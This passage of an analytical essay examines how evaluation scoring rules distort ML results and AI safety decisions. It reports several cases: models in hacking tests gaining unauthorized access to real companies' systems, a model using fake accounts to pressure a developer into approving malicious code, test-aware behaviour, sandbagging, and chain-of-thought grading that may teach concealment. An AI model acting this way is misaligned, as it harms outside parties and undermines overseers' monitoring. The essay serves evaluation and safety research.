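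Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) recount this example in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, where they also looked for the same effect on a large scale. They used a language model to rate how closely a citing sentence matches the original finding, from 1 (a different claim) to 5 (the same claim). They then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same finding, where one paper in each pair also cited an intermediary that had described the finding. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 points lower on average. When the intermediary's description was less faithful, later descriptions were also less faithful.

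A difference of 0.06 is very small, and papers that cite intermediaries may differ in other ways, so the typical citation loses little by being second-hand. But an average can hide a few serious losses. For example, dropping one short condition about delay may hardly change a similarity score even if it changes what a scoring rule measures.

Fields can also forget earlier criticism. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) sorts 257 papers about evaluation from 1981 to 2024 into 22 recurring concerns. Seven of these, including the reliability of significance tests, appeared in none of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024. Some may have disappeared because researchers had settled them. But the share of papers on whether a better score means a more useful system fell from 8.5% before 2022 to 2.5% afterwards, and the work on ROUGE suggests that this question is still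 open.

### The cost of going first

Even an author who knows a rule is flawed has a reason to use it. Suppose two published systems score 0.92 and 0.94 under a lenient rule, and a new system scores 0.93 under that rule and 0.24 under a strict one. These numbers are made up, but they are similar to the anomaly detection results on the Mars rover data.

| System | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
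| Old system A | 0.92 (copied) | 0.17 (if re-run) |
| Old system B | 0.94 (copied) | 0.21 (if re-run) |
| New system | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Random numbers | 0.95 | 0.19 |

If the author publishes only the strict score, the table shows 0.24 next to 0.92 and 0.94. Careless readers will think the new system failed, and even careful readers cannot compare it with anything. If the author publishes only the lenient score, the new system looks competitive.

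Publishing both scores removes most of this penalty, because the lenient one still allows comparison with older work. But the strict score is hard to interpret without other strict scores to compare it with. Adding random numbers as a baseline takes a few lines of code and helps a lot, since it shows that the lenient scores are worthless and that 0.24 is slightly better than chance. Re-running the old systems under the strict rule helps the author most, because the new system then has the best strict score, which gives the author a reason to prefer that rule.

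But the author cannot know this in advance. If system B had scored 0.30, the extra work would have made the paper harder to publish. So authors who expect to do well under a strict rule are the most likely to re-run old systems, and their choice of systems and settings deserves some scrutiny. Still, someone only has to do this work once, and then other authors can copy the strict scores as easily as they copied the lenient ones.

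### Selection without bad intentions

Flawed methods can spread even if nobody weighs the pros and cons in this way. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 honest laboratories that test hypotheses and can publish a new finding only if it is positive. Careful work reduces false positives but takes longer. Labs that publish more are more likely to produce new labs, which inherit their methods with small random changes.

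They also compared two fixed types of lab, and their settings show how large the advantage of carelessness can be. Both types detect 80% of true effects. The careful lab wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses and starts a study in 62.5% of time periods, while the careless lab wrongly confirms 20% and starts one in 76.5%. If one hypothesis in ten is true, as in their main simulation, the output per period is:

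careful lab: 0.625 × (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 papers

careless lab: 0.765 × (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 0.20 papers

The careless lab publishes about two and a half times as many papers, but only 31% of its findings are true, compared with 64% for the careful lab. In the full simulation, carefulness fell steadily to its minimum. Smaldino and McElreath then made half of all studies replications and gave a failed replication a penalty 100 times the value of a publication. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, because a few careless labs always escaped detection, and they published the most and had the most successors.

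Researchers began warning in 1962 that studies in the social and behavioral sciences were too small to detect the effects they were looking for. In 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011, the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement.

The simulation models hypothesis testing, so it applies to scoring rules only by analogy. Like a careless method, a lenient rule produces publishable results more often for the same effort. But the simulation's outcome depends on its assumptions. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let labs use extra effort to choose more plausible hypotheses as well as to test them carefully. Careful labs then had more true effects to find, and their simulation had two stable outcomes, one with careful labs and one with careless ones. Strict scoring might similarly help a machine learning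 group if it shows early which ideas to abandon.

### The case for keeping an imperfect rule

Some researchers keep an old scoring rule because it lets them compare results across many years and research groups. Information retrieval, the study of search engines, is an example of what can happen when researchers don't make such comparisons. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected results published between 1998 and 2008 on standard test collections from TREC, a series of public competitions in which research groups ran their search systems on the same documents and queries. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little evidence that search had improved overall.

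The main reason was weak baselines. Authors compared a new method with a poor version of an old one, and Armstrong and colleagues found that these baselines often scored below the median system in the original competition. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, reports that only three of the 108 papers in the survey had results on the main search task that beat the best original automatic entry. On one collection, Terrier, a free search program, scored higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Progress was possible, since scores did improve on a different task, finding the key pages on a topic.

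Lin (2018) contrasts information retrieval, where hand-picked comparisons were common, with language processing, where authors copy the existing table of results and add a row, so the table becomes an informal leaderboard. He thinks a paper with hand-picked comparisons would be unlikely to pass review at a leading language-processing conference. Copying tables therefore discourages hand-picked comparisons, but it also keeps old scoring rules in use.

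Constantly switching scoring rules would also make results hard to compare across papers. If every translation paper had chosen a different one of the 108 alternatives to BLEU, readers could have compared very little. Researchers who want to switch also have to agree on a replacement, and the replacements for point adjustment often rank different detectors first.

But a shared rule is not enough to make results comparable. The search researchers mostly used the same rule, mean average precision, but their results were hard to compare because they created 83 different test collections out of 11 original ones and chose their own baselines. Translation researchers also shared a rule but processed the text in different ways. Results are comparable only if researchers use the same data, code and settings, and they can standardize these for a better rule too.

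### When rankings survive

The case for keeping a shared but imperfect rule depends on whether it ranks systems correctly even when their scores are wrong. The formula in the first section shows that it does if it makes errors at the same rate for every system, although the gaps between their scores shrink. If the gaps halve, researchers need about four times as many test questions to detect them as reliably.

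Similar systems are most likely to have equal error rates. For example, when researchers corrected the tie-breaking, the knowledge graph models with few tied scores kept their order, but models with many ties fell below them. An old rule is therefore least reliable for comparing a new kind of system with an old one, which is when researchers most want to know whether the new approach is better.

BLEU can also misrank strong systems of the same kind. In a 2020 competition for translating Japanese into English, one system led by 1.1 BLEU points, but the runner-up scored slightly higher under chrF, another automatic rule, and human judges also ranked it higher. In the Chinese-to-English competition, the system that people ranked first came fourth under BLEU, although only 0.3 points separated the top four. BLEU may still be able to distinguish a strong system from a weak one, but papers about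 new methods usually depend on smaller differences.

The disagreement can be systematic rather than random. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023), automatic rankings of systems that summarize medical studies often ran opposite to human rankings. Keeping the old rule for the sake of comparison would then lead researchers to prefer the worse system.

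### What has displaced flawed rules

Criticism has mostly led researchers to add new scoring rules without dropping the old ones. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. BLEU was still the most common automatic scoring rule in translation papers, appearing in 81.5% of them. COMET, a newer rule that compares meaning, had ranked second since 2022 and usually appeared alongside BLEU.

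Researchers can switch quickly when a new method is convenient. The share of these papers that used model graders rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. But only 254 of the 679 papers that used model graders (37%) compared the graders' verdicts with human judgments. A flawed grader could therefore become standard the same way earlier rules did.

Showing that random numbers beat published systems is probably the quickest way to discredit a scoring rule, because readers need no statistics to see the problem. If a paper includes the number of prompts tried, readers can also add the stronger random baseline proposed by Yauney and Mimno to its results without running any model. But a baseline does not supply a replacement rule, and some papers still report point-adjusted F1 years after random numbers beat published detectors under it.

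Replacement code makes switching easier. SacreBLEU let researchers keep BLEU while removing one source of error, and knowledge graph libraries now include safer ways to break ties. Such code helps most when the better setting is the default, because researchers then use it even if they haven't read the criticism.

Conferences can require all authors to change at once, so that nobody is disadvantaged by changing first. Dhar and colleagues compared their 22 concerns with the checklists that authors complete for two major venues, ACL and NeurIPS. The ACL checklist covers eight and the NeurIPS checklist six. Both include statistical uncertainty, and the ACL checklist also includes the implementation and settings used for each score. Neither covers leaderboard practices or whether a higher score means a more useful system. Dhar and colleagues note that the presence of a checklist item does not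 show that authors follow it.

Benchmark maintainers can go further by correcting the rule and re-scoring old systems. The developers of the program repair benchmark fixed some of its faulty test scripts, and ConvKB's author released new code with lower scores. But such corrections do not change tables that other authors have already copied, and some of ConvKB's original scores continued to appear in later work.

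## What scoring rules change in safety and capability decisions

AI companies use test scores to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. A lenient scoring rule raises scores, which can make these decisions too cautious when the test measures dangerous capabilities and not cautious enough when it measures safe behavior.

| What the test asks | Lenient errors | Strict errors |
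|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | overstate danger | understate danger |
| Did the jailbreak work? | overstate danger | understate danger |
| Did the safeguard hold? | overstate safety | understate safety |
| Was the model honest? | overstate safety | understate safety |

The jailbreak and safeguard rows can describe the same replies. If string matching counts random words as compliance, it is lenient toward the jailbreak and strict toward the safeguard, and it overstates the danger in both rows. Whether a rule is lenient therefore depends on which outcome it counts as a success.

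A company that overestimates danger may restrict a model it could safely have released, while one that underestimates danger may expose other people to harm. That is a good reason to lean toward lenient grading in dangerous-capability tests and strict grading in safeguard tests. But if a capability test is so lenient that every model passes, it can't show when a model becomes dangerous.

An agent that does nothing also gets a perfect score on any safety test that counts only harmful actions. A weak agent may score nearly as well because it fails at most of the harm it attempts, but safety that comes from incompetence disappears as models improve.

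### One model on both sides of a 50% line

Suppose a company has decided to add safeguards once a model solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model succeeds on 30% of attempts at each task, and the test counts a task as solved if any attempt passes.

| Grader | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 30% | 51% | 76% |
| Rejects 25% of successes | 23% | 40% | 64% |
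| Accepts 30% of failures | 51% | 76% | 94% |

With one attempt and an accurate grader, the model scores 30%, which is 20 points below the 50% threshold. A second attempt raises the score to just above the threshold, and so does a single attempt with a grader that accepts 30% of failures. If the grader instead rejects a quarter of the successes, the model needs three attempts to pass. A 50% threshold therefore means little until the company has fixed the number of attempts and measured the grader's errors.

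The table exaggerates the effect of extra attempts, because real tasks are not equally hard. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have brought it to about 96%, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it could rarely or never do. Even so, Sol would have passed a 60% threshold with four attempts but not with one.

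Anthropic faced a similar problem with an estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research. In August 2026 it told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a speedup of more than two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

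In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

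### Ruling out a capability and forecasting ordinary use

Counting the best of many attempts inflates a model's leaderboard score, but it makes sense when testers want to rule out a capability. If a model fails with its safeguards off, more attempts than an attacker would make, and a grader that accepts doubtful cases, an attacker with the same tools should fail too. Errors from leniency only raise the score, so they can't undermine this conclusion.

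Developers run some tests without safeguards. noze notes that GPT-6 Astra's highest hacking scores came from a version without the safeguards in the released product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the two as forms of one model. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Its scores are better for predicting what most users will get, but the less restricted Mythos is the better one to test when trying to rule out a danger.

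The upper bound can still fail, for example if an attacker makes more attempts than the testers did. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, testers who make 100 attempts have a 37% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who makes 1,000 will almost certainly succeed. After n attempts with no successes, the highest success rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n.

Strict errors raise that limit. If the grader rejects half of all real successes, 100 recorded failures are consistent with a success rate of about 6% instead of 3%. Running more attempts doesn't help if the model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

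Whether an attacker can tell which attempt worked depends on the task. Someone breaking into a computer usually sees at once when an attack works, so the best-of-50 score is close to what they would get. Someone following a laboratory procedure may need weeks to find out that an attempt failed, so the best-of-50 score is still a valid upper bound on what they would get but a poor forecast of it.

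In ordinary use, the first attempt usually matters most. A security team that cannot easily check GPT-6 Astra's analysis of a program should plan for the model to fail one task in eight, not one in 125.

The cautious way to score a safeguard test is to count the safeguard as broken if any attempt gets past it. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will probably let through at least one of 100 independent attempts. The 99% figure alone would be reasonable for predicting what happens when a user asks once, but it would mislead a company worried about someone who keeps trying.

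### Scoring practice in 2026

Some thresholds are written descriptions rather than percentages. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description has no pass mark, so someone has to judge which test results satisfy it.

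Judgment also matters more once models reach the top of a test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a document with nearly the same title, makes this point about research automation, noting that Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated and that the company is now less confident in rating the risk as low. A saturated test can't rule anything out because it no longer shows where the model's ability ends.

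Asking staff how useful a model is avoids the ceiling but has its own scoring problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. This is the same kind of error as recording an ungraded conversation as a failure, and here it made the model look less dangerous. In a survey of 20 people, one such answer would shift the result by five percentage points.

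Some tests compare models with people. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR (2026) writes in its June progress report that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. A random program would almost certainly score zero, so a human baseline is more informative than a no-skill baseline. METR also used eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

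A published score can be hard to interpret if the test or the model's settings have changed. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix of the system card. Anyone comparing Astra with another model has to check that both were tested on the same version. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". It also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark, from maximum to high.

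#### Checking transcripts

A final score may not show how an agent achieved it, so developers also search transcripts, which record everything the agent did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, during hacking tests, gained unauthorized access to systems belonging to real companies or other outsiders. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

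Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR, the company came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

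Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, like submitting the ground truth to a grader, but four cases are very few. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would have a 6% chance of catching all four if they were independent. These four all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they were not independent, and the scan could be good at finding this kind of incident and poor at finding others. Planting various kinds of artificial incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of what it misses.

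False alarms also matter at this scale. If Claude flagged one in 1,000 harmless transcripts, it would produce about 9,200 false alarms, and people would have to read them all to find four real cases.

Training can also make transcripts less trustworthy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to a disclosure that Anthropic had exposed models' chains of thought to grading during training. A grader that penalizes suspicious reasoning may teach a model to avoid bad behavior, or only to stop writing about it.

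#### Models that recognize a test

Even if a grader judges every transcript correctly, the score can mislead if models behave differently when they think they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. If awareness explains it, the follow-up results overstate how safe the newer models are.

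Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models responded worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for models that most often misidentified what the test was about.

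They then changed what a model was told about the test. Telling the model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Giving it the correct objective raised the score substantially, and giving it a wrong objective lowered it. This suggests that counting how often a model mentions a test isn't enough to correct its score, because what the model believes the test is for matters more.

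OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits that try to provoke bad behavior. Each method has different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a high score on one. But they can share a weakness, for instance if a model recognizes both fixed tests and audits as evaluations. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that we still lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

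### Could the evidence have revealed a higher risk?

Just as a capability test is checked by asking how a model with no skill would score, a safety assessment should be checked by asking whether a dangerous model could pass. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is severely misaligned in some hidden way, and its assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment would catch 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch only 30%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 7%, a reduction that hardly justifies the effort.

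METR applied this kind of reasoning in October 2026 to Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

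The distinction matters because the two reasons for low risk do not last equally long. Limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. If Anthropic's methods could not have detected a higher risk, a finding of low risk for the next model would be weak evidence, even if the company followed the same procedure carefully.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would probably have been too reassured.

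METR had reached similar views earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognized the tests. In its May review, METR agreed that the risk from research automation was very low but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later test results and because there were no public reports of the model having automated any key field. The lack of reports is informative only to the extent that people would have noticed and published such a case.

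The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to run the assessment on models that have a known fault. Anthropic's *Risk Report* draws partly on experience with training processes that the company designed to be adversarial. Models with built-in faults are a useful check, but those faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

Outside groups are also starting to check developers' tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues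 that it falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Progress that does not depend on a benchmark

The mathematical results of 2026 rule out bad scoring as the main source of apparent AI progress, even though random numbers have beaten published detectors. AI systems wrote proofs of major theorems, and proof-checking software verified them. The software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, and it gives no credit for plausible wording or a partial match with a reference. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but that is much easier than checking the proof.

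Researchers have also obtained results on their own open questions, without a benchmark. The Alignment Research Center studies ways to estimate a program's average output by analyzing how it works instead of running it on many random inputs. It had conjectured that such methods can always beat random sampling by a certain margin. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that they achieved this margin for several kinds of problem, but that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The researchers had no reason to be lenient with a disproof of their own conjecture.

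A correct proof remains correct however many failed attempts came before it, so selecting the best attempt cannot inflate the result, but it can make the model seem more reliable than it is. A model that proves one famous theorem may have failed on many others, and it may be wrong about everyday questions where nobody checks its answers.

Inflated scores are a poor reason to expect weak models. Scoring successive generations of models with equal leniency understates the improvement between them, so a company that lowered every capability score to correct for inflation could notice a dangerous ability too late. It would do better to measure the error in each test.

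### A short audit

Anyone with access to a test's outputs can carry out the following checks, most of them in a day or two.

1. Calculate the chance level for the actual mix of answers and the actual scoring rule.

2. Run random, constant and empty outputs through the same code as the real system. For a safety test, include an agent that does nothing and a model with a known fault.

3. Write down how many attempts the system had at each task, how many prompts or settings the testers tried, and who or what picked the best. If users could not have made that choice, report the score for a single attempt as well.

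4. Have people read a random sample of the passes and a separate random sample of the failures, without telling them which is which. If they read 60 passes and find no mistakes, up to 5% of all passes could still be wrong.

5. Use both samples to estimate both error rates. Suppose a grader passes 240 of 400 outputs, and people read 60 passes and 60 failures. They find that six of the passes are wrong and three of the failures are right. Scaled up, about 24 of the 240 passes are wrong and about 8 of the 160 failures are right. The true success rate is then about 56%, compared with a reported 60%. The grader accepts about 14% of wrong outputs and rejects about 4% of right ones. If the decision depends on a 58% threshold, the sample is too small to settle it, and people need to read more outputs before anyone relies on the score.
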